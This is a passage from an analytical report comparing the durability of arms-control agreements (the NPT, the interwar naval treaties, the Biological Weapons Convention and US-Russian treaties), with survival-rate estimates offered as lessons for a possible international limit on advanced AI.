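Those who expect the treaty to erode usually point first to disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its duty to disarm. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) expects many other members to conclude that the five now care only about stopping new countries from getting the bomb. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre warns that some non-nuclear members could come to question whether non-proliferation is the best way to protect themselves. Another concern is the changing balance of power. *Durable institution under fire?* notes that the treaty did well when two superpowers, and later one, dominated the world, and asks whether it can withstand competition among several.

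The case for the NPT's resilience is that most members would gain little by leaving. They don't want nuclear weapons, and withdrawal would alarm their neighbours and put their civilian nuclear trade at risk. Many of the countries most frustrated by slow disarmament backed a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but they have stayed in the NPT.

Predictions of the treaty's collapse have a poor record. After India's test in 1974, officials wondered whether the treaty was dead. In 2004 a UN panel warned that the erosion of the non-proliferation regime could become irreversible and lead to a cascade of proliferation, but only North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states since then.

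The resilience argument is convincing about the treaty's legal survival, because the treaty would still bind the remaining members if several countries left. It is less convincing about the spread of nuclear weapons, which depends on the few countries that could build a bomb and might want one. Polls in South Korea regularly find majority support for a national arsenal, and better inspections would not replace American protection if South Koreans lost faith in it. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb. Iran's departure alone would probably not destroy the treaty, but the danger would be much greater if Saudi Arabia or another neighbour then left too.

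## Two comparison cases: the interwar naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited large, countable weapons such as missiles and launchers, and the parties had some means of checking them. Two non-nuclear agreements are more extreme cases of how hard or easy weapons are to hide. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which take years to build and are very hard to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since March 1975, bans weapons that a country can develop inside ordinary-looking laboratories, and it has no inspections.

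### The Washington and London naval limits

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new battleships while under pressure to cut spending. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships each country should scrap or stop building. The three countries agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023). France and Italy also signed the treaty, which entered into force on 17 August 1923.

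The 1922 treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers. A second treaty, signed in London in April 1930, capped smaller warships too, though France and Italy did not accept that part. The 1922 figures below come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), and the 1930 figures come from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

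| Tons allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | No cap | No cap |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | No cap | No cap |

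The ratio of capital ships for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no country could start building one for ten years, and the London treaty extended this ban to the end of 1936. Each government had to tell the others the size of every new capital ship and carrier and when construction began and ended, but nobody had a right to inspect the ships.

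Japan's naval leaders had considered 70 per cent of American tonnage essential. They accepted 60 per cent because they thought Japan would lose a shipbuilding race. The treaty also barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. This made it much harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan, so the terms were better for Japan than the ratio suggests.

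Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the Washington Naval Treaty mostly ratified decisions governments had already made. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, admitted that there had been no chance of building the fleet he had planned, and politicians in London and Washington were already cutting naval spending. This helps explain why the governments signed, but it explains the following years less convincingly. A government that cancels battleships during a recession can order new ones when the economy recovers, yet the building holiday lasted long after the slump of the early 1920s.

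### Innovation around a numerical limit

The treaty let navies improve the old capital ships they kept by adding up to 3,000 tons to each for protection against aircraft and submarines. Japan began rebuilding its oldest battlecruisers in 1924, and according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*, it strengthened their protection almost to battleship standard. The ships became slower because the rules did not let Japan change their engines. In 1930 the powers informally agreed to allow more extensive work, and Japan then radically rebuilt its older battleships. It is unclear how much this improved them, since their designs were out of date.

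The American navy adapted to the ban on new Pacific bases by working on floating dry docks, which could repair ships far from home, as well as on naval aviation and long-range submarines. In a U.S. Naval Institute interview (2009) about his book *Agents of Innovation*, the historian John Kuehn says that the treaty was partly responsible for these developments. Pearlman (2010), reviewing the book, thinks Kuehn proves that the treaty made the American navy stronger by 1941. This may give the treaty too much credit, since Kuehn himself says that the navy developed the blueprint for its wartime fleet in these years, but not most of the ships.

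The largest gap in the 1922 treaty was that countries could build any number of smaller warships, as long as each stayed within 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. Navies responded by building heavy cruisers close to those limits. Costlow quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who wrote that Japan led the world in designing these cruisers and meant them to substitute for battleships. Competition also moved into destroyers and submarines. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), calls the battleship holiday a fiction. That seems too strong, because a cruiser with 8-inch guns was much weaker than a battleship with 16-inch guns, and by his own figures the three largest navies gave up almost 1.8 million tons of capital ships.

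The London treaty closed part of the gap by capping the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also limited the size of individual submarines, in most cases to 2,000 tons, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. But these caps came eight years after the Washington treaty, when navies had already built many of the ships. If a compute limit left out some route to dangerous AI, negotiators might have to close that gap much faster.

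Some countries also understated the size of their ships. Japan's Myōkō-class heavy cruisers, which it began building in 1924, displaced about 11,600 tons, well over the 10,000-ton limit. In the 1930s Japan reported its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons when they displaced about 11,000. The Mogami class carried 6.1-inch guns, which made the ships light cruisers under the London treaty. From 1939 Japan replaced these with 8-inch guns, making the ships heavy cruisers. This was a form of breakout, although the limits had already lapsed.

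Naval Gazing (2019), a specialist blog, acknowledges that this cheating was extensive but considers it unfair to dismiss the treaties as ineffective. That judgement is sound at least for battleships, because a navy could hide a thousand tons or more in a cruiser but could hardly have hidden an extra fleet of battleships.

### Japan's notice and the end of the limits

The Washington treaty was to remain in force until 31 December 1936 and to continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Notice from any one of the five countries would end it for all of them. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date. The treaty ended because of that notice, although people often say that it expired.

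In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the Japanese government said it wanted to abolish the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. It also denied that it intended to expand its navy. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) expressed regret on behalf of the United States but accepted that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty".

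Resentment of the ratio was one reason for Japan's decision. At the London conference Japan had again asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, it got roughly that for smaller warships as a whole but only 60 per cent for heavy cruisers. Maurer and Maurer emphasise that Japan's view of the United States changed. In 1922 Japanese leaders had feared that the Americans would win any building race. By the 1930s the Depression had turned American politics inward, and Japan's naval leaders believed that the United States would not use its industrial advantage. This change seems to explain the timing better, because the ratio had been unequal from the start.

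Japan withdrew from naval talks in London in January 1936. Its spokesman said that it would not start a building race, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936). The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that year without Japan. It kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced the largest permitted gun to 14 inches, provided the other Washington powers accepted the smaller gun limit, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. The treaty also let its members exceed the limits if an outside country did so first, so it could do little to restrain an arms race with Japan.

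The Washington treaty and the London treaty of 1930 both ended on 31 December 1936, except for the London treaty's rules on submarine warfare. The Washington treaty had been in force for a little over thirteen years, or almost fifteen counting from its signature. Papers Past's *Naval Freedom* reported that Japan's navy minister welcomed the end of an unjust restriction.

The United States was slow to respond. Krepon notes that in 1936 it planned to build up to the strength the treaties allowed only by 1942. It later ordered a fleet far too large for Japan to match. In September 1941, Japanese officials warned in a government document that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and Japan attacked in December 1941.

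Costlow argues that the treaties contributed to this failure of deterrence, partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that a later agreement might require the navy to scrap. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930, blamed Congress, the president and public opinion instead. Stimson has the stronger case, since the United States did not build all the ships the treaties allowed. But Costlow may be right that hopes for another treaty made it easier to delay building after Japan gave notice of withdrawal.

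### A ban without inspections

Britain proposed a separate treaty banning biological weapons in 1968, and the United States ended its own programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Washington and Moscow negotiated the final text and removed two important parts of the British draft: a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. Governments signed the convention in April 1972.

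The BWC forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. By July 2001, 143 countries had ratified it, according to USINFO (2001), a news service of the American government. Members can consult one another about suspected violations, but the treaty has no inspectors like those who check nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons and thought they had little military value, so it had less reason to insist on inspections.

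The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some run by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making biological agents if the government expected a major war, and together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. Its delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

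In 1979 an accident at a military laboratory caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, later admitted the cause, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Other governments had no right under the convention to inspect the laboratory. The most important evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a major research facility defected to Britain.

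Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Leitenberg says that Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied its existence, although he had already agreed to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar. He was politically weak by then, and his own military officials lied to him about the programme. It was also much easier to deny a secret weapons programme than a huge radar that satellites could photograph.

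In September 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister admitted that banned activities had continued until that March, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. By that account Moscow had broken the convention for its first seventeen years. The United States and Britain believed the programme was still running in September. Russia agreed to open its laboratories to inspectors on a reciprocal basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992). Foreign assistance programmes gained access to many civilian facilities and helped to convert them. But talks on access to the military laboratories ended in 1996, and three of these were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Russia says it has no biological weapons or illegal programme, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, but outsiders have no reliable way to confirm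 this.

It can also be hard for a country to prove that it is complying. After November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. They ended the deception in 1971, before the convention opened for signature. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that it did not influence Moscow's decision to cheat. Even so, if Soviet leaders believed the claim, they could not have used inspections to disprove it.

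### The rejected protocol

BWC members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, partly because of the discovery of the Soviet programme. According to NTI, the draft would have provided for random visits to check countries' declarations, procedures for clarifying doubts, and investigations of suspected weapons work.

When negotiators met in July 2001, speakers representing more than fifty governments supported using the draft protocol as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that the United States would not support further talks on the same approach, according to Whitehair and Brugger. Brugger reported in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that the United States proposed ending the negotiating process in December, and that members suspended that year's review conference in the dispute that followed. The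 convention remained in force without the protocol.

The American government argued that the protocol would not improve its ability to verify compliance and would put security secrets and confidential business information at risk, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The first objection was serious, because vaccine factories and weapons programmes can use much of the same equipment, and a few visits might have given false reassurance. Some other governments were also making demands that might have prevented agreement even if the United States had stayed in the talks.

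But a verification system can be useful without catching every small laboratory. The Soviet programme employed people at dozens of sites and included plants for wartime production. Declarations and visits might have forced it to shrink or run a greater risk of discovery. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied security agreements for lessons about AI and concluded, probably correctly, that the lack of verification undermined the BWC. Still, demanding inspections in 1972 might not have produced a better outcome, because the Soviet Union was already expanding its programme and might have refused to sign.

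### Why the weaker treaty has lasted longer

The BWC has been in force for more than 51 years, nearly four times as long as the Washington treaty. But the Washington treaty effectively limited battleship building by all five of its members, while one of the BWC's most powerful members broke it from the day it took effect until at least 1992.

The BWC may have survived partly because it was easy to break in secret. Japan could not secretly build a battle fleet equal to the American one, so it had to leave the Washington treaty if it wanted to compete. The Soviet Union could keep its biological weapons and remain a respectable member of the BWC, while leaving would have gained it little and drawn attention to the programme. Judging treaties by how long they last can therefore make an unverified ban look stronger than a limit that constrains its members.

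The BWC still has some value. Many of its members probably never wanted biological weapons, and the treaty gives governments a legal basis for objecting when another country develops them. The Soviet Union also had to hide its programme, which would have made it harder to use the weapons as an open threat. A similar ban on superintelligence could also survive for decades, but a single successful violation might defeat its purpose.

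## Why three treaties ended and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not

The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START differ from the NPT in several ways that might explain why they ended and it did not.

| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty | New START | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 2 | 2, later the United States and Soviet successor states | 2 | 191 by the UN's count |
| Duration clause | Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | 25 years, then indefinite from 1995 |
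| Verification | Satellites and other remote means | Remote means, plus inspections until 2001 | Remote means, inspections until 2020, data exchanges until 2023 | International inspections of members without nuclear weapons |
| Alleged violation | Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | Russia's 9M729 missile | Russia's suspension from 2023 | Secret programmes in Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran |
| Technology change | Better missile defences | New cruise missiles and armed drones | New Russian weapons outside the limits | Spread of uranium enrichment |
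| Unbound rivals | North Korea, Iran and others building missiles | China and others | China | India, Israel and Pakistan |
| Who ended it | United States withdrew | United States withdrew | Nobody; it expired | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

All four treaties faced an alleged violation, a change in technology and rivals outside their limits, so none of these is enough by itself to end a treaty. Each treaty also let a party withdraw on three or six months' notice by citing its supreme interests, so the legal right to leave does not explain why only the NPT lasted. The NPT differs from the others mainly in how many countries belong to it and which countries it restricts. Four cases are too few to show how much each of these two differences matters.

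### Two parties or 191

A bilateral treaty ends when one party leaves. If the same rule had applied to the NPT, North Korea's withdrawal announcement in January 2003 would have ended it after almost 33 years, close to the 31 years of the INF Treaty and the nearly 30 of the ABM Treaty. Much of the difference in lifespan therefore comes from this rule. Still, only one of about 190 countries has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, so the typical member has been far more reliable than the United States or Russia was in their bilateral treaties.

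A large membership does not always protect a treaty, because negotiators can choose how many withdrawals will end it. The Washington Naval Treaty had five members, and Japan's notice ended it for all of them. Helfer cites a 1952 convention on women's political rights that would end if withdrawals left it with fewer than six members.

A treaty's drafters cannot choose whether the remaining members will still want it after one member breaks it. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) compares agreements between rivals to contracts, which a party can reasonably leave if the other side substantially violates them. Leaving a near-universal treaty such as the NPT over a violation would often be counterproductive. When Russia built a missile banned by the INF Treaty, the United States could gain the freedom to build similar missiles by leaving. Japan would gain nothing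 from leaving the NPT over North Korea's bomb unless it wanted a bomb too.

NPT members can also punish a violator without giving up the treaty. Koremenos (2011) points out that the NPT has no formal provisions for punishment, despite severe enforcement problems. She argues that states sometimes leave them out deliberately, on the understanding that punishment may follow anyway. Sanctions on Iran and North Korea fit this account.

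The NPT is still partly a contract. Kaplow (2013) writes that in many agreements, states give up an action in return for similar restraint by others. If enough members cheated, the rest might reconsider their own restraint. Christopher Ford, a former US non-proliferation official, writes that governments have struggled since North Korea's departure with how to handle possible further withdrawals.

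### New technology and outside rivals

Technology is the most plausible explanation for the end of the ABM Treaty, since the United States left to build defences that the treaty banned. It explains the other cases less well. The 9M729 was a ground-launched cruise missile, a kind of weapon that both countries had built before the INF Treaty, and New START would have expired in 2026 regardless of new technology. The spread of enrichment technology made it easier for NPT members to get closer to building a bomb, yet the treaty survived.

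A new weapon's effect on a treaty seems to depend on who expects to gain from the weapon and whether the other side has something to trade. In 1972 the United States was worried about Soviet missile defences, while the Soviet Union was more worried about the American lead in offensive weapons, so each had a reason to accept limits on both. By 2010 the United States would not negotiate legal limits on its defences, and Russia could no longer obtain such limits by offering offensive cuts. The five nuclear-weapon states have not faced this problem under the NPT, because they already have the weapon that it denies to others.

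A rival outside a treaty gives a party a reason to reject limits it would otherwise accept. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues this about Russia and China, and adds that what deters one may not deter the other. But a treaty can still last for decades with a rival outside it. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years without China as a member.

The NPT avoided some of this strain because the countries most likely to leave never joined. India and Pakistan would each have had a strong reason to withdraw if the other had built a bomb. Some countries joined on the treaty's terms alone, and Washington and Moscow could offer additional incentives, such as an alliance, to those that needed them. The superpowers could leave out and penalise countries that would have been too hard to persuade. This made the membership more stable, but it also means that the treaty's long life is little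 evidence of how it would have coped if the hardest cases had been members.

### American politics and relations with Moscow

Some scholars argue that arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow succeeded only when three conditions held: both governments kept their other disputes from disrupting the negotiations, American presidents had support from both parties, and the two sides managed the spread of new missiles and defences. In their view, arms control declined after 2001 because all three conditions weakened.

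The evidence on American politics is fairly strong. Republican presidents signed the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I, and could usually count on Democratic votes. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that governments pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims in the ABM Treaty. An agreement like that can attract people who want different things. In the 1990s many Republicans stopped seeing any benefit in such agreements. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, and in 2010 Republican senators fought New START even though senior military leaders testified for it. Since 1991 no Republican administration has negotiated a verifiable nuclear arms treaty with Moscow and brought it into force.

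Republican presidents also made both withdrawals in the table, but American politics cannot explain why Russia built the 9M729 missile or suspended New START. According to New Books Network (2026), Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can also make agreements between adversaries possible. Gorbachev's rise before the INF Treaty looks like an example.

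Worsening relations only partly explain why the treaties ended. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty when its relations with Russia were good, and said so in its notice of withdrawal. New START inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* describes arms control as already precarious before the full-scale invasion of 2022. The war led Russia to suspend New START and made a successor harder to negotiate, but it cannot explain why earlier treaties ended.

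Changes in relative power fit the two withdrawals better. The Russian economy shrank from $516 billion in 1990 to $195 billion in 1999, in current dollars, so when the United States left the ABM Treaty, it had little to fear from Russia's response. Russian military spending then rose from about $9 billion in 2000 to $88 billion in 2013. During those years Russia complained about the INF Treaty and broke it by testing a banned missile.

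The claim that arms control treaties last only if governments protect them from their other quarrels is close to circular, because a government's willingness to protect a treaty is hard to tell apart from its willingness to keep it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) also disputes that such protection is desirable. It argues that Washington tends to tolerate violations for the sake of the arms control process, which may prolong an agreement but can damage American security. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty but withheld a new agreement until Moscow gave way, which suggests that a government can do better than either tolerating a violation or leaving the treaty.

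### Why governments choose end dates and exits

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) presents a formal model of how states can make credible agreements when they do not know who will benefit most. In the model, states learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains, and they can then renegotiate it. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they want a limited term. But a limited term is less useful when events unrelated to the agreement also affect the results, because it is then harder to learn how the agreement is working.

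Her main case is the NPT, which wary industrial countries were willing to accept indefinitely only after 25 years of experience with it. An end date can therefore help a treaty last if its members like what they learn in the meantime. New START's end date had the opposite result, because by 2026 each government had learned that it wanted limits on different weapons.

Helfer compares exit clauses to an insurance policy. Governments cannot be sure what their partners want, how they will behave or what shocks may come, so an easy way out makes them more willing to join and to accept deeper commitments. It may also lead a dissatisfied government to leave openly instead of cheating in secret. But other parties have less reason to invest in an agreement that their partners can easily abandon. Negotiators have to make exit hard enough to discourage opportunists but not so hard that governments refuse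 to sign.

States can also leave, or threaten to leave, as a way to bargain. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, to press them to change, and later rejoined. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty led to talks with the United States.

The NPT is much harder to leave in practice than its text implies, because a departing member alarms its neighbours and may face sanctions or an attack. Its formal exit terms do not explain why it has outlasted the other treaties, since it requires only three months' notice, while the ABM and INF treaties required six. The article *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to be easy to leave.

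### When inspections reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring must show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it helps a rival to attack or outcompete that state. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and then no agreement is possible.

They set this out in a model with two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. If the watching state has no inspectors and relies on its own intelligence, an agreement can hold only if

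δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Secret arming costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. *W* is what the newly armed state could expect from a conflict, and *V* is what it would get if the agreement collapsed. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose. *S* is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. δ discounts future gains and losses.

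As an illustration, suppose λ is 10 per cent, *W* exceeds *V* by 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. Ignoring the discount, the temptation to cheat is worth 4, and the agreement holds only if the watching state detects at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. If its satellites and spies detect only a fifth, it needs inspections. But inspectors might discover how to attack the other state's bases, and the watching state might then gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it.

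Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three different settings. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991 because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them as a check on Germany. Governments could limit battleships because spies could count them. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

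The theory explains why agreements are rare better than it explains how long they last. But it suggests that an agreement can decay when relations worsen, because inspections that seemed harmless between cooperative governments may start to look dangerous. Russia stopped exchanging New START data while the United States was arming Ukraine, which fits this pattern. The NPT partly avoids the trade-off because inspectors mainly visit civilian nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states do not have to expose their arsenals. Iran's experience shows that the trade-off can still be severe for a member that fears an attack.

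### Do weakly verified agreements last longer?

*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Denver, tested whether the design of an agreement affects how long it lasts. Budlong started with 48 agreements in a dataset compiled by the political scientist Sarah Kreps and kept the 29 that had entered into force. For each one, she recorded whether it had a body for settling disputes, any form of verification, at least one nuclear-armed party, and a provision for transferring technology. She counted an agreement as long-lived if it lasted more than 24 years.

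Budlong used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features shared by cases with the same outcome. She found that agreements without verification tended to last a long time. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification. She suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification, because too little gives parties no confidence in the agreement and too much may intrude on their sovereignty or cause disputes over technicalities.

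A simpler explanation is that agreements that require little of their members need little verification. Two of her examples are the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had lasted 47 and 46 years. In both, countries voluntarily coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. Members have much less reason to leave a voluntary group than a treaty that makes them destroy missiles, and less need to inspect one another.

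The data also cannot show that verification shortens an agreement's life. Eight agreements had verification, a dispute body and a nuclear-armed party but no technology transfer, and seven of them were long. The eighth counted as short only because it was too recent to have passed 24 years by 2021, and the same was true of the other six short agreements. Budlong acknowledges that removing the seven short agreements would leave no variation in the outcome. She also treated an agreement as still in force if another had replaced it, so the five-year SALT I agreement counted as long.

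Budlong did not separate bilateral from multilateral agreements, although she recommends doing so. She also says that an agreement's long life does not mean that its parties comply with it. She cites research by Andrew Reddie, who found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements with no verification and in those with the most demanding inspections. Her results do not show that negotiators could make an AI agreement last longer by weakening its verification.

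### Whom the limits bind

The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START restricted the two countries that had the power to end them. Each country had to keep deciding that limits on the other were worth accepting limits on itself. The NPT lets its five nuclear-weapon states keep the weapons it forbids to everyone else, so they have little reason to leave and a strong reason to stop others from leaving. If this argument is right, the treaty has lasted because it is unequal. If it had required the five to disarm by a fixed date, some of them would probably have left or never joined.

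This explains the strongest members' behaviour well but is less convincing about the other members, whose consent the treaty also needed. Many of them value their neighbours' restraint enough to go without nuclear weapons themselves, and a clear majority of members backed indefinite extension in 1995, when they could have asked for another fixed term.

Regional agreements support this reply. The Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, and no member is a nuclear-armed state with an exemption. Budlong counted it as 52 years old in 2021. Its members evidently value a ban that applies to all of them equally. The comparison is imperfect because few Latin American countries have ever been close to building a bomb.

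The two explanations are compatible, since the exemption keeps the strongest states in the treaty and mutual security keeps most of the others in. Neither incentive would do much to preserve a limit on superintelligence that restricted the leading AI powers themselves, because those countries would have no exemption and each would have to rely on the restraint of a rival that could leave.

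## Estimating how long negotiated limits last

The dates of the four nuclear treaties can give a rough failure rate, or hazard, which is the chance that a treaty still in force will lapse in a given year. This rate gives the odds that a similar treaty would last ten years, or fifty.

The ABM Treaty was in force for 29.7 years, the INF Treaty for 31.2 and New START for 15.0. By early December 2026 the NPT had been in force for 56.8 years. That makes about 133 treaty-years in total, with three lapses:

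3 lapses ÷ 132.7 treaty-years = 2.3 per cent a year

If the rate never changes, the chance that a treaty lasts at least *t* years is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate. For 50 years, λt is 0.0226 × 50, or 1.13, which gives a 32 per cent chance of survival. The median life is about 31 years, so half of all treaties with this failure rate would lapse before then.

### Counting a treaty that is still in force

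The NPT is still in force, so nobody knows how long it will last. The usual way to include it is to count its 56.8 years in force but no lapse. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, because its minimum lifespan is known but its maximum is not. Leaving the NPT out would limit the estimate to treaties that ended, while treating 56.8 years as its full lifespan would add a lapse that hasn't happened and raise the lapse rate to 3 per cent.

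Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* covers 7,966 international agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. About 20 per cent had ended, after 7.3 years on average. That figure understates how long American agreements usually last, because it leaves out the majority that were still in force. When those are included, the average was already 15.3 years. Dividing the roughly 1,600 endings by the roughly 122,000 total years in force gives a failure rate of 1.3 per cent a year. If that rate held, the average agreement would last more than 70 years.

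### How uncertain the rate is

With only three lapses, the true rate could be very different from 2.3 per cent. The exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 6.6 per cent a year. At the low end, 133 treaty-years would produce 0.6 lapses on average, with a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more. At the high end, they would produce 8.8 on average, with the same chance of three or fewer. The interval is called exact because its calculation does not rely on a large sample, but it makes no allowance for a poor choice of treaties.

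This uncertainty slightly raises the chance that a limit lasts a very long time. At a rate of 2.3 per cent, the chance of lasting a century is only 10 per cent, so a higher rate could lower it by at most 10 percentage points, while a lower rate could raise it by more. One standard way of averaging over the possible rates assumes, before looking at the data, that each doubling of the rate is equally likely, so that a rate between 1 and 2 per cent, for example, is as likely as one between 2 and 4 per cent. Averaging this way raises the chance of lasting 50 years from 32 to 38 per cent, and of lasting a century from 10 to 19 per cent.

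### Separating the bilateral treaties from the NPT

The three bilateral treaties lapsed after 75.9 treaty-years in total, a failure rate of 4.0 per cent a year. The same method gives an interval of 0.8 to 11.6 per cent. At 4.0 per cent a year, half of such treaties would lapse within 18 years.

For the NPT alone, the same division gives a failure rate of zero because the treaty has not lapsed, though it still could. Its survival so far does suggest an upper limit on the rate. At 5.3 per cent a year, a treaty would have only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 56.8 years, as the NPT has, so 5.3 per cent is a reasonable upper bound.

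That bound is higher than the bilateral rate. A treaty with a 4 per cent annual failure rate would have about an 11 per cent chance of lasting as long as the NPT has, so the NPT's survival is limited evidence that it is more durable than the bilateral treaties. Its structure is better evidence, since it does not end when one member leaves.

Another approach uses only the treaty's age. It assumes that the present is a random moment in the treaty's total lifespan, so the share of that lifespan already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The chance that a treaty *T* years old lasts another *t* years is then T ÷ (T + t). The NPT is 56.8 years old, so its chance of lasting another 50 years is 56.8 ÷ 106.8, or 53 per cent.

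Estimating how much longer a treaty will last from its age is useful when we know nothing else about it, but we know a good deal about the NPT, including that Iranian lawmakers have submitted bills to leave it. The method also can't be used for a new agreement, which has no age to start from.

The table gives the chance of survival under each approach, using unrounded rates. In the last row, the years are additional years from now.

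| Basis | Failure rate per year | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four treaties, central estimate | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| All four, low end of interval | 0.5% | 95% | 91% | 87% | 79% | 63% |
| All four, high end of interval | 6.6% | 52% | 27% | 14% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Three bilateral treaties | 4.0% | 67% | 45% | 31% | 14% | 2% |
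| NPT alone, upper bound | 5.3% | 59% | 35% | 21% | 7% | 0.5% |
| NPT alone, "lasted this long" rule | Falls with age | 85% | 74% | 65% | 53% | 36% |

Every row gives a treaty a better than even chance of lasting ten years, but only the low end of the interval does so for a century. Although the exact rate is very uncertain, the record therefore suggests that a treaty meant to last a decade is much more likely to last as long as intended than one meant to be permanent.

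### A wider set of treaties

The four treaties are only one possible reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate a rate. The next table adds seven other agreements. The Antarctic Treaty bans military activity in Antarctica, and the Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons. Open Skies let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, so it was more a transparency measure than a limit. Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted restrictions and monitoring in return for sanctions relief.

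| Agreement | In effect from | Status | Years counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 23 June 1961 | In force | 65.5 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 10 October 1963 | In force | 63.2 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 10 October 1967 | In force | 59.2 |
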